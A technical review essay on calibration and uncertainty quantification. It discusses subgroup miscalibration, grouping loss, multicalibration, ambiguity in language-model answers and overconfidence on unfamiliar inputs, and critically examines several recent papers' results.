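A classifier that is underconfident about one group and overconfident about another can look well calibrated overall. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found this in a neural network that predicts heart disease, using 70,000 patient records with 15,000 held out for testing. After they recalibrated the network with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.74%. But when they compared average confidence with accuracy at each age, the network was underconfident by at least five percentage points for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. The gap averaged 2.04% across ages, almost three times the ECE.

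The difference can be much larger. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 0.75, and is always right for patients under 50 but right only half the time for older patients. If the clinic sees equal numbers from both groups, three-quarters of the labels are correct and the ECE is zero, but confidence and accuracy differ by 25 points within each age group. Kelly and Smyth prove that with K classes this gap can reach 1/2 − 1/(2K) while the ECE is zero. It can be larger if the classifier does worse than guessing in one of the groups.

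They found a more serious case in a network trained on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

| Recalibration | ECE | Average gap by age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Platt scaling | 4.57% | 10.13% |
| Beta calibration | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Beta calibration within age bands | 1.64% | 2.11% |

Before recalibration, the network was overconfident at every age and every score, so no errors cancelled out and the two measures were equal. Its confidence was near 100% for everyone, although its error rate was far higher around age 50 than among younger or older people. Standard recalibration adjusts confidence using only the original confidence, so it lowered everyone's by a similar amount, too much for some ages and too little for others. Fitting separate corrections for several age bands removed most of the remaining gap without raising the ECE.

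These results count against uncertainty as a global trust signal, but they don't show that it fails within any age group. The error rate may rise steadily with the uncertainty score among both the young and the old, but along different curves. A gap of zero at every age wouldn't prove that uncertainty is reliable within each age group either, because Kelly and Smyth average over all the scores at a given age, so overconfidence at high scores and underconfidence at low ones would cancel.

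Kelly and Smyth could check for a gap by age because age was in the records. For a language model answering exam questions, nobody knows in advance which groups matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for them automatically. For each answer, they compute a residual by subtracting the model's confidence from 1 if the answer is correct or from 0 if it is wrong. They then train a small network to rearrange the questions so that those with similar residuals lie close together. They estimate the calibration error for a new question by averaging the residuals of its neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. A clearly negative average means overconfidence, and a clearly positive one means underconfidence.

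They applied this to twelve language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, none instruction-tuned, on four datasets. Three had multiple-choice questions, and the fourth asked which of two responses a person had preferred. For each of the 48 model-dataset pairs, the method marked one region as overconfident and another as underconfident, and they compared the calibration error in the worse region with the error over the whole test set. In 18 pairs, the region's error was higher by at least 0.06. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the difference was 0.124, in a region with 41% of the questions.

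Some of the 18 regions are much weaker. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had a difference of 0.110 on a harder version of the exam, but its region held only 0.7% of the test questions, or about eight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the 18 regions average 41% of the test data, but the sizes they list for the individual combinations average about 26%.

A search for the worst region will find a difference even in noise. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training labels 20 times for each of six combinations and repeated the procedure. The difference was larger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones in all six. But for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters on the preference data, the difference was 0.063 with shuffled labels and 0.135 with real ones, so this combination would have passed the 0.06 mark even with shuffled labels.

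They attribute such results to random fluctuations, but another explanation seems at least as likely. Shuffling also destroys the relation between confidence and correctness, so in shuffled data the confident answers are overconfident and the doubtful ones underconfident. The method can find these errors simply by learning to sort questions by confidence, and an ordinary reliability diagram would already show them. Shuffling labels only among answers with similar confidence would be a stricter test.

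Confidence can't explain all of the hidden error, though. Isotonic regression, which uses only confidence, lowered the overall calibration error but was unreliable within regions, and it often worsened calibration on questions that were already well calibrated. Corrections based on the neighbours lowered the error in both kinds of region without that side effect. In several model families, the variation between regions also grew with model size, but this hasn't been tested beyond 14 billion parameters.

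### Grouping loss

When groups with the same score have different error rates, the score has lost information, and grouping loss measures how much. Let η(x) again be the chance that the label for input x is correct, and let a(u) be the average of η over all inputs with score u. For the squared error used in the Brier score,

grouping loss = E[(η(X) − a(U))²]

This is the variance of the true chance of being correct among inputs with the same score, averaged over the scores. Recalibration can make the stated confidence equal to a(u), but the variation around a(u) remains.

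Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of patients. Sixty percent of them have cancer, but the set could be made up of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups are the same size, the Brier score is 0.24. Calibration error contributes nothing, and grouping loss contributes 0.16, the square of the 0.4 difference between each subgroup's cancer rate and the average. The remaining 0.08 is irreducible because nobody can predict which patients in the 20% subgroup are ill. The usual division of the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and base uncertainty can't separate the 0.16 from the 0.08, although a better classifier could remove the 0.16.

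For the easy and hard photographs, the grouping loss is slightly larger than the improvement from using the score. If the clinic recalibrates the two levels to their pooled error rates, 8.5% and 27.2%, using the score lowers the Brier score by 0.0087 compared with giving every photograph the same risk. Also knowing whether each photograph is easy or hard would lower the Brier score by a further 0.0090, which is the grouping loss.

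Nobody can observe η(x) for a single photograph, because each one has only one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead divide the inputs into regions and compare accuracy between regions at the same score. If a score of 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another of equal size, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01, and more if η also varies within either region. Evaluators have to put nearby scores into bins to make this estimate. If accuracy differs between the scores in a bin, binning adds variation that the original classifier didn't have, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of the added variation. They found grouping loss in widely used image and text classifiers, most noticeably when the test data differed from the training data.

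A strictly increasing recalibration function can't change grouping loss, since inputs that shared a score still share one afterwards. A function that merges scores can only increase it or leave it the same. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that standard calibration lowered one language model's Brier score to 20.27 but raised its grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14 on the same scale. A correction designed to account for subgroups reduced the Brier score to 18.98 and the estimated grouping loss to zero. An estimate of zero means that the regions compared no longer differed, but differences could remain within them.

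### Calibration among neighbours

An evaluator can compare each prediction with the outcomes of similar inputs instead of using fixed regions. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) call a classifier locally calibrated if, for every input, the total difference between its class probabilities and the class frequencies among the input's neighbours, summed over all classes, is at most a tolerance ε. Closer neighbours count more, and a setting called the bandwidth determines how fast a neighbour's weight declines with distance.

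Both lists add up to one, so any excess in one class must be balanced by shortfalls in others, and no single probability can be off by more than ε/2. If the confidences of two photographs differ by more than ε, the more confident prediction must therefore also have the higher accuracy among its neighbours. Local calibration rules out large reversals, even between photographs from different parts of the input space.

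A classifier can have a low binned calibration error and still be poorly calibrated locally, because errors from overconfident and underconfident neighbourhoods can cancel when they fall in the same bin. Barbera and colleagues prove that a high binned error does imply poor local calibration, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10, their training method reduced the average local calibration error by 36% and the largest by about 64%.

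The result of the local calibration test depends on the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is very large, every photograph is a neighbour of every other, and the test only compares each prediction with the overall frequencies. If it is very small, a photograph may have a single neighbour, whose outcome is either right or wrong. Calling a classifier locally calibrated therefore means little without stating the bandwidth and the measure of distance.

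### Calibration in every group, and predicting one's own mistakes

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group that belongs to some chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so a patient can count as a woman, as a person over 60 and as a woman over 60. If calibration is exact at every score in every group, then for U = 1 − C

P(E = 1 | U = u, G = g) = u

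for all of them. The groups then share one risk curve, and it rises. For these groups, the score meets the definition of a global trust signal, as long as the same holds in every setting of use.

Conversely, if all the groups share a strictly rising curve ρ, the clinic can replace each score u with ρ(u), and the new score is exactly calibrated in every group. Requiring such a shared curve is therefore the same as requiring calibration in every group, apart from one change of scale.

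Approximate multicalibration promises less. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use a standard definition for a two-class predictor p(x), the stated probability that the outcome Y is 1:

multicalibration error = max |E[(Y − p(X)) · c(X)]|

The maximum is over a chosen collection of test functions c, which take values between −1 and 1 and may depend on the input and the prediction. If c is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, the expression is the group's average calibration gap multiplied by its share of the population. An error of 0.01 therefore still allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 5% of the patients.

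Gollakota and colleagues connect this definition with a practical question: can another model predict how badly the classifier will do on a given input, better than the classifier's own probability does? For squared error, a stated probability p implies an expected loss of p(1 − p). The actual loss differs from this by

(Y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (Y − p)(1 − 2p)

Suppose a classifier assigns a malignancy probability of p = 0.30 to each lesion in a group where half are malignant. If that probability were correct, the expected squared error would be 0.21, but the average is 0.29. The difference of 0.08 is the calibration gap of 0.20 multiplied by 1 − 2p = 0.40. A loss-prediction model that can identify this group can predict the higher loss. When p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, and the loss is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Predicting squared error therefore cannot detect miscalibration at p = 0.5,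 and can barely detect it close to 0.5.

The blind spot matters less when the loss is simply whether the label is wrong. The classifier's own estimate of this loss is U, and E − U equals Y − p or p − Y, depending on the label, so there is no factor that shrinks toward zero. Let m(x) be another model's estimate of the chance of error, and define its advantage as the reduction in average squared error:

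advantage = E[(E − U)²] − E[(E − m)²]

In general terms, the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues is

½ · (best advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

The test functions come from the differences between the other models' estimates and the classifier's own, and the bound on the right allows for a slightly larger set of models. The bound on the left follows from expanding the squares, which shows that the advantage is at most 2 · E[(m − U)(E − U)]. If m has an advantage, then m − U must be correlated with the classifier's calibration errors, so the inputs where the two estimates differ show where the classifier is miscalibrated. For the bound on the right, a known calibration error can be used to correct U, and the corrected score has an advantage.

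A clinic can therefore audit the score by training a model to predict the classifier's errors from the photograph, the patient's details and the score, then testing it on new cases. If the model predicts errors better than the score does, some group is miscalibrated. If it doesn't, that is evidence of calibration only for groups that this kind of model could have found. When the score is calibrated overall, the most that knowing a patient's group can improve predictions is the between-group part of the grouping loss, which was 0.0090 for the easy and hard photographs.

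Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor on credit default and bank marketing data, with 13 and 15 subgroups respectively, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier's worst subgroup was more miscalibrated. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the advantage was also concentrated in the miscalibrated subgroups. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the loss predictors had almost no advantage, even within subgroups. A classifier that is well calibrated overall therefore doesn't necessarily have hidden errors in subgroups, at least on small tabular datasets with subgroups chosen in advance.

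A classifier that passes such an audit where it was built can also fail it where it is used. Gollakota and colleagues describe a model for reading X-rays, trained on pooled data from several hospitals. One hospital may have doctors' notes and patient histories that the developer never saw. These records may show the hospital that two patients with nearly identical X-rays and the same score have different risks.

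Rabanser and Papernot apply the theorem to selective prediction, but they draw a stronger conclusion than it supports. They treat any advantage in loss prediction as a sign that the classifier ranks its predictions badly. Classifier B from earlier ranked its predictions perfectly, giving 0.99 to its correct labels and 0.98 to its wrong ones. A model that predicted B's errors exactly would still have a large advantage over B's stated confidence, entirely because of the scale of B's scores. If the clinic first recalibrates the score overall, a remaining advantage does show that some inputs with equal scores have different chances of error, and so that a better ranking exists. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only the ensembles and the networks with self-adaptive training could reliably predict their own loss, and these methods also had the smallest gaps from a perfect ordering.

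### A claim about one range of scores

In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gardoș (2026) argues that uncertainty is useful only in one range of scores. The study used 4,000 images, half real and half AI-generated, which Gardoș selected from a public collection by searching their descriptions for political keywords. Gardoș trained two networks, EfficientNet-B4 and the smaller ResNet-18, to label images "real" or "fake", using 2,800 images for training, 600 for validation and 600 for testing. The uncertainty scores came from 20 passes with Monte Carlo dropout and from an ensemble of five networks.

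Over the whole test set, uncertainty detected errors very well, as the error-detection AUROCs show.

| Uncertainty score | EfficientNet-B4 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, dropout | 1.0000 | 0.9923 |
| Variance, dropout | 0.9995 | 0.9971 |
| Variance, ensemble | 0.9892 | 0.8842 |

Gardoș then tested whether variance helps predict errors once the confidence is known, using four bands of the predicted probability that an image is fake. Within each band, the analysis compared the error rates of high-variance and low-variance images, first for the upper and lower halves by variance and then for narrower groups, down to the top and bottom fifths.

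| Probability of "fake" | EfficientNet-B4, halves | EfficientNet-B4, fifths | ResNet-18, halves | ResNet-18, fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55–0.65 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 0.65–0.75 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.75–0.85 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 0.85–0.95 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

Almost all the statistically significant differences were in the top band. Gardoș concludes that uncertainty is a conditional trust signal rather than a universal one, and that it helps separate safer from riskier predictions among confident ones.

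The band results can't be correct for a test set of this size. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of images, so the smallest nonzero difference between two groups of equal size is one error divided by the group size. A difference of 0.004 between two equal halves therefore requires about 250 images in each, or 500 in the band. For ResNet-18, a difference of 0.006 between the top and bottom fifths requires at least 154 images in each fifth, or about 770 in a single band. The test set has only 600 images. All four bands also lie above 0.5, so together they can contain only images that the network called fake, which number 297 for EfficientNet-B4 and 306 for ResNet-18.

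They also contradict the AUROC of 1.0000. With dropout, EfficientNet-B4 made 21 errors and 579 correct predictions, so an AUROC that rounds to 1.0000 means that every error had higher entropy than every correct prediction, except for at most one tie. With two classes, entropy depends only on confidence, so there must be a confidence cutoff with only errors below it and only correct predictions above it. Any band entirely on one side of the cutoff has an error rate of either 0% or 100%, whatever the variance. Only the band that contains the cutoff can therefore have a difference between its halves, but the table has a difference in all four bands.

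The perfect AUROC is consistent with the network's other results. The network called nine real images fake and 12 fake images real. In every pairing of one of these real images with one of these fake ones, the real image has the higher predicted probability of being fake. That makes 108 misordered pairs out of 90,000, which limits the network's ordinary AUC for telling real from fake to 0.9988. The reported value is 0.9988, so at most a handful of other pairs were out of order, and the mistakes must have been the least confident predictions both among the images called real and among those called fake. The error is therefore most likely in the band analysis, whose results are not evidence for or against the conditional claim.

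Gardoș describes the overall relation between uncertainty and error as weak, but the global results for EfficientNet-B4's entropy show a very strong one. The network misclassified every image above the entropy cutoff and none below it, and the risk curve never falls on those 600 images. However, the test was easy because the same politicians, prompts and image generators could appear in the training and test sets. When the fake images came from generators that the network had never seen, EfficientNet-B4's accuracy without dropout fell from 97% to 90%. Gardoș does not report how well uncertainty detected errors in that setting.

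The study still illustrates why global measures can't establish whether variance adds information beyond confidence. Variance tends to be high when confidence is low, so it can have an excellent AUROC overall without helping a user distinguish between two predictions with the same confidence. Most of the comparisons in the AUROC are between predictions whose confidences are far apart. At a fixed confidence, the question is whether the classifier is calibrated for both high-variance and low-variance predictions.

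A sound test would need many more images. Distinguishing error rates of 1% and 4%, about the difference Gardoș reports for the top band, takes about 420 images in each half, or 840 in that band alone. The test would also have to allow for differences within the band, since a prediction at 0.86 is likely to have a higher variance and a higher chance of error than one at 0.94. It could avoid bands by training one model to predict errors from confidence alone and another to predict them from confidence and variance. If the second model does better on new images, variance adds information, and that model's predictions show at which confidence levels it does so.

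## Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Groups of inputs can have different risk curves for two common reasons. Some inputs are ambiguous, meaning they don't determine a single answer, so a classifier's uncertainty can be high even when its answer is acceptable. Others are unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

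Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. A melanoma and another kind of lesion may look identical in a photograph, and a classifier can't tell them apart however many photographs it is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which may have been trained on too few examples of a rare lesion or be too simple to capture the pattern.

Researchers often estimate both with an ensemble. If p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities pₘ, then

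H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + [H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ)]

The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' average entropy serves as the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which measures how much the members disagree, serves as the epistemic part.

Suppose four networks classify two photographs as benign or malignant. For the first photograph, every network gives "malignant" a probability of 0.5. For the second, two networks give it a probability of 1 and the other two give it 0. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for each photograph, but by this formula it is all aleatoric for the first and all epistemic for the second. If the averaged probabilities are calibrated, either photograph's label has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the split makes no difference to whether a doctor should trust the label. The split does affect what to do next, because more training might settle the second photograph,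 while the first needs a biopsy.

### Can the two be separated?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, show that researchers disagree on how to define the kinds of uncertainty they are trying to separate. For the second photograph, only two possible models remain, and they contradict each other. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models consider it maximal here, while those who define it by how many models still fit the data consider it close to zero. A third group defines it by distance from the training data, so their answer depends on how many similar photographs the networks have seen.

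Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error no matter how much data there is. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because a linear model can't remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better kind of model could. Even the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question may be reducible if a chatbot can ask the user what they meant.

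In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, which are meant for that task. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds that the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks grow, so that the total uncertainty follows the aleatoric estimate.

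In the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that bias, the error that all members of an ensemble share, makes the usual methods overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. For example, five straight lines fitted to curved data will agree closely, and the part of the curve they all miss will look like noise.

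Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested this using 13 regression datasets (where the task is to predict a number) with real inputs and artificial targets. Because they generated the targets themselves, they could calculate which functions remained plausible after a model had seen its training sample. For squared error, their epistemic uncertainty is

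variance of the plausible functions + (their average − the model's prediction)²

Most of the 17 methods tested tracked the variance better than the whole sum, so they missed the model's bias. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over possible functions, came closest to the true values.

A possible solution is to stop deriving both estimates from the same probabilities. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict reducible error and another to predict persistent disagreement about the label. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates without harming the predictions. The method requires training data that show where labels are ambiguous, such as several people's labels for each case. A clinic with one diagnosis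 per photograph doesn't have such data.

### When several answers are right

A photograph of a lesion may be ambiguous, but the lesion still has one true diagnosis. A question put to a language model can have several correct answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examine what this does to uncertainty scores. They write p* for the true distribution over answers and p for the model's distribution, and split the total uncertainty, measured by cross-entropy, as follows:

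CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The aleatoric part is the entropy of p*. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p is from p* and is zero when they are equal.

If only one answer is correct, the divergence is −ln p(correct answer), and two theorems connect it to the entropy of p. The first is that high entropy implies a large divergence, because a model with high entropy can't give any answer, including the correct one, a high probability. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.5, the divergence is at least 0.69.

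The second theorem concerns low entropy and holds only with high probability. Suppose that 80% of a model's predictions have an entropy of at most 0.056, which means that the top answer has a probability of at least 0.99. Whenever such an answer is wrong, the log loss is at least −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If the average loss over all predictions is 0.10, wrong answers can therefore make up at most

0.10 / (4.6 × 0.8) = 2.7%

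of the confident ones. This is a bound on selective risk, so it supports the usual advice directly, provided that the average loss is known for the population in question.

The first theorem fails when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen) and gives each a probability of one third. Its entropy is high, but its prediction matches a uniform p*. The same problem can occur in an ensemble. If three models are each certain of a different component, their disagreement is maximal, but their average also matches p*.

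Tomov and colleagues also prove that for any output p over K answers, the divergence can be zero for one p* and ln K or more for another. They conclude that no function of p can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But nearly the same gap exists for a confident prediction when only one answer is correct. With a probability of 0.99 on the top answer, the divergence is 0.01 if that answer is right and at least 4.6 if it is wrong. The experiments, rather than the proposition alone, therefore have to show that uncertainty scores stop working on average.

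To estimate p*, Tomov and colleagues counted how often each answer appears together with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. They compared these with TriviaQA, whose questions they treat as having one answer. They measured concordance, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the larger divergence also has the higher uncertainty score. The table gives the results on four sizes of Gemma 3 for semantic entropy, which samples many answers, groups those with the same meaning and takes the entropy over the groups.

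| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Larger models had a better score on TriviaQA and a worse one on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often gives varied answers because it doesn't know any correct ones, so its entropy still indicates ignorance. A large model may vary its answers because it knows several correct ones. Similarly, disagreement among an ensemble of three different language models had a concordance of 0.85 on TriviaQA but only 0.51 on MAQA*. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores were lower when the divergence was larger. "Near-random" fairly describes the larger models' results on MAQA*, but not the results on AmbigQA*, where many questions have almost no ambiguity.

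These results measure how far a model's distribution is from p*, not how often its answers are wrong. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire-triangle question is never wrong, but its distribution is far from p*. Tomov and colleagues substitute a probability of 0.01 for missing answers, which gives this model a divergence of about 2.2. A model that gave the only correct answer to an ordinary question a probability of 11% would have the same divergence. A user who wants one correct component has no reason to care whether the model always answers "oxygen" or gives an even mixture, so that user can't learn from this experiment how often low-uncertainty answers are wrong.

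### Wrong answers to ambiguous questions

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested how well six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, predict wrong answers. They used AmbigQA, TriviaQA and NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions on which the evidence may conflict, and counted an answer as correct if it matched any acceptable one. The error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy for questions with little ambiguity, but was similar at low and high entropy for highly ambiguous ones.

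Uncertainty still predicted errors on ambiguous questions, but less well than on unambiguous ones. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, an error predictor based on semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.789 on unambiguous questions and 0.680 on ambiguous ones. A predictor combining all six scores had AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.719, respectively. The same uncertainty score therefore supports more trust on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones, and a single curve pooled across both groups misdescribes each.

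Staliūnaitė and colleagues then tried to correct for ambiguity. In one design, they trained two small networks to predict errors from the uncertainty scores, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. A third network estimated how likely a question was to be ambiguous, and they used this estimate to weight the first two. In another design, they used the true ambiguity label to choose between the two networks. The table gives Qwen3's prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ordering of errors and 1 for a perfect one.

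| Dataset and scores | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Iterative prompting measures how much a model's answers change when the prompt includes its earlier answers. A second design, which adjusts the error estimate by the predicted ambiguity, did slightly better on TriviaQA, with 0.761 for semantic entropy and 0.813 for all six scores.

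Surprisingly, predicted ambiguity often helped more than the true labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But the network that predicts ambiguity was built on uncertainty scores, so it may have supplied information about errors that a single score lacked. Iterative prompting fits this second explanation best, since predicted ambiguity nearly tripled its result while the true labels did not improve it. Predicted ambiguity added much less when the error predictor already had all six scores.

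The labels may be another reason. A language model labeled the TriviaQA questions, and the reported accuracies imply that it marked nearly half of them as underspecified, although Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the ambiguous share at about 16%. The human labels in AmbigQA give a cleaner estimate of how much it helps to know whether a question is ambiguous. Using them raised the ratio by 0.05 for semantic entropy and 0.02 for all six scores.

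On NCQA, the true labels raised the ratio for all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967, but only because no answer can count as an error when both "yes" and "no" are acceptable. All eight of Qwen3's errors on the 100 test questions were among the 18 unambiguous ones, so the ambiguity label alone identified most of the correct answers.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

Ambiguity mostly makes high uncertainty hard to interpret. Unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous for a user who trusts low uncertainty, as a very simple classifier can illustrate. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of the input and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a clinic's version uses only the diameter d of a lesion in millimetres, and the clinic trained it on lesions between 2 and 10 mm:

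P(malignant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.5d − 3)))

| Diameter | Sum | Confidence in "malignant" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 1 | 0.73 |
| 16 mm | 5 | 0.993 |
| 32 mm | 13 | 0.999998 |

Quadrupling the diameter takes the lesion far outside the training range and reduces the uncertainty score from 0.27 to about 0.000002. The same happens with any number of features. If x is the input, w the weights and b the bias, scaling the input by s changes the sum to s(w·x) + b. Unless w·x is exactly zero, this sum goes to plus or minus infinity as s grows, and confidence goes to 1.

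The extra confidence would be justified if malignancy kept becoming more common as lesions got larger. But a harmless birthmark can also be 32 mm wide, and the formula extends the trend even though the clinic has no data on lesions of that size. The bound on confident mistakes from the previous theorems doesn't help either, because it depends on the average loss, which nobody knows for such cases.

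Many neural networks become more confident as inputs move far from the training data. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLUs is linear within each of many regions of the input space. An input moving outward along a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits usually grow in proportion to the distance. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that such networks therefore become arbitrarily confident far from the training data in almost every direction. The same year, Ovadia and colleagues compared many methods on shifted data and found that uncertainty estimates generally got worse as the shift grew, with ensembles the most robust.

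The mathematical result concerns inputs at extreme distances, but pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph can be a thousand times brighter than the training images. An image of a new kind of lesion may lie well within that range. Researchers have to test whether a classifier is confident about such an image, and the result may vary with the kind of change. For example, heavy image corruption made error ranking much worse in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-10 experiments.

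### Feature distance

If low uncertainty can't be trusted far from the training data, a natural remedy is to measure how far an input is from that data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simple version with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The distance score measures how far an image's features, the 512 numbers the network computes just before its last layer, are from their average for the predicted class. A logistic regression then combined this score with the highest class probability and the entropy.

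| Score | Error-detection AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| One minus highest probability | 0.923 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 |

Distance contained information about errors, but adding it to the two confidence measures made the ranking worse, especially among the most trusted predictions. Adding it also slightly improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.026 to 0.019, so calibration and ranking again moved in opposite directions. Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the regression let noise in the distance reorder the many images with almost equal confidence.

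Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* used only ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with one network and one training run. Its results are evidence against replacing confidence with this kind of distance for familiar images. They don't show whether distance would help with unfamiliar images, or whether a more refined distance would do better.

### Robustness scores

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate how wrong a model could be before its prediction would change, rather than estimating how wrong it is. A prediction that stays the same under large changes to the model is robust, and a user should trust it more.

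Their methods work for generative classifiers, which model the joint probability of a class c and a set of features f. Global robustness increases with the difference between the joint probabilities of the two leading classes, c₁ and c₂:

Δ = P(c₁, f) − P(c₂, f) = P(f) · [P(c₁ | f) − P(c₂ | f)]

The second form shows why this could help with unfamiliar inputs. It multiplies the usual confidence margin, in brackets, by P(f), which is small when the features are rare. A case with a margin of 0.99 and features that occur once in a million cases has a Δ of about 0.000001. A doubtful case with a margin of 0.2 and features that occur in 1% of cases has a Δ of 0.002, so it counts as more robust. Local robustness instead measures how much the model's individual parameters, such as how common each feature is within each class, can change before the label changes.

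Detavernier and De Bock compared six uncertainty scores on 14 small tabular datasets, measuring average accuracy as the classifier rejected more and more of its least reliable predictions. Local robustness was the best score on 6 datasets for naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, and on 7 for generative forests, a more flexible model. They then made the task harder for naive Bayes by training it on only 50 examples and randomly changing 20% of the feature values in them. Local robustness was best on 9 datasets in this harder test.

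On a dataset of Portuguese students' exam results, average accuracy with the highest-probability score fell from 0.921 to 0.857 in the harder setting, while with local robustness it fell from 0.944 to 0.898. Most gains were smaller, with local robustness beating the best uncertainty score by less than 0.02 in seven of its nine wins, and on a heart-scan dataset it lost by 0.04. Uncertainty scores therefore became relatively weaker under this kind of shift but were still useful. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Robustness quantification* (2025), reports a clearer difference, with robustness holding up under shift and small samples while uncertainty scores got worse.

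Global robustness did poorly on most datasets, probably because many rare combinations of features are easy to classify. But for naive Bayes in the ordinary setting, averaging its ranking with an uncertainty ranking did better than either ranking alone on 8 of the 14 datasets. So a weak score can add information, though the distance in *ShiftGuard* did not, and how the scores are combined may matter as much as what they measure. Neither approach is tested here on truly new kinds of input, and Detavernier and De Bock have yet to extend local robustness to image classifiers.

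### What happens outside the training range

Regression experiments make it easier to see how uncertainty changes with distance from the training data, because researchers can choose the true function and leave gaps in the data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, with none in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many settings of its weights, both became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The variance from Monte Carlo dropout stayed roughly constant. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, dropout's predictions were far off inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there.

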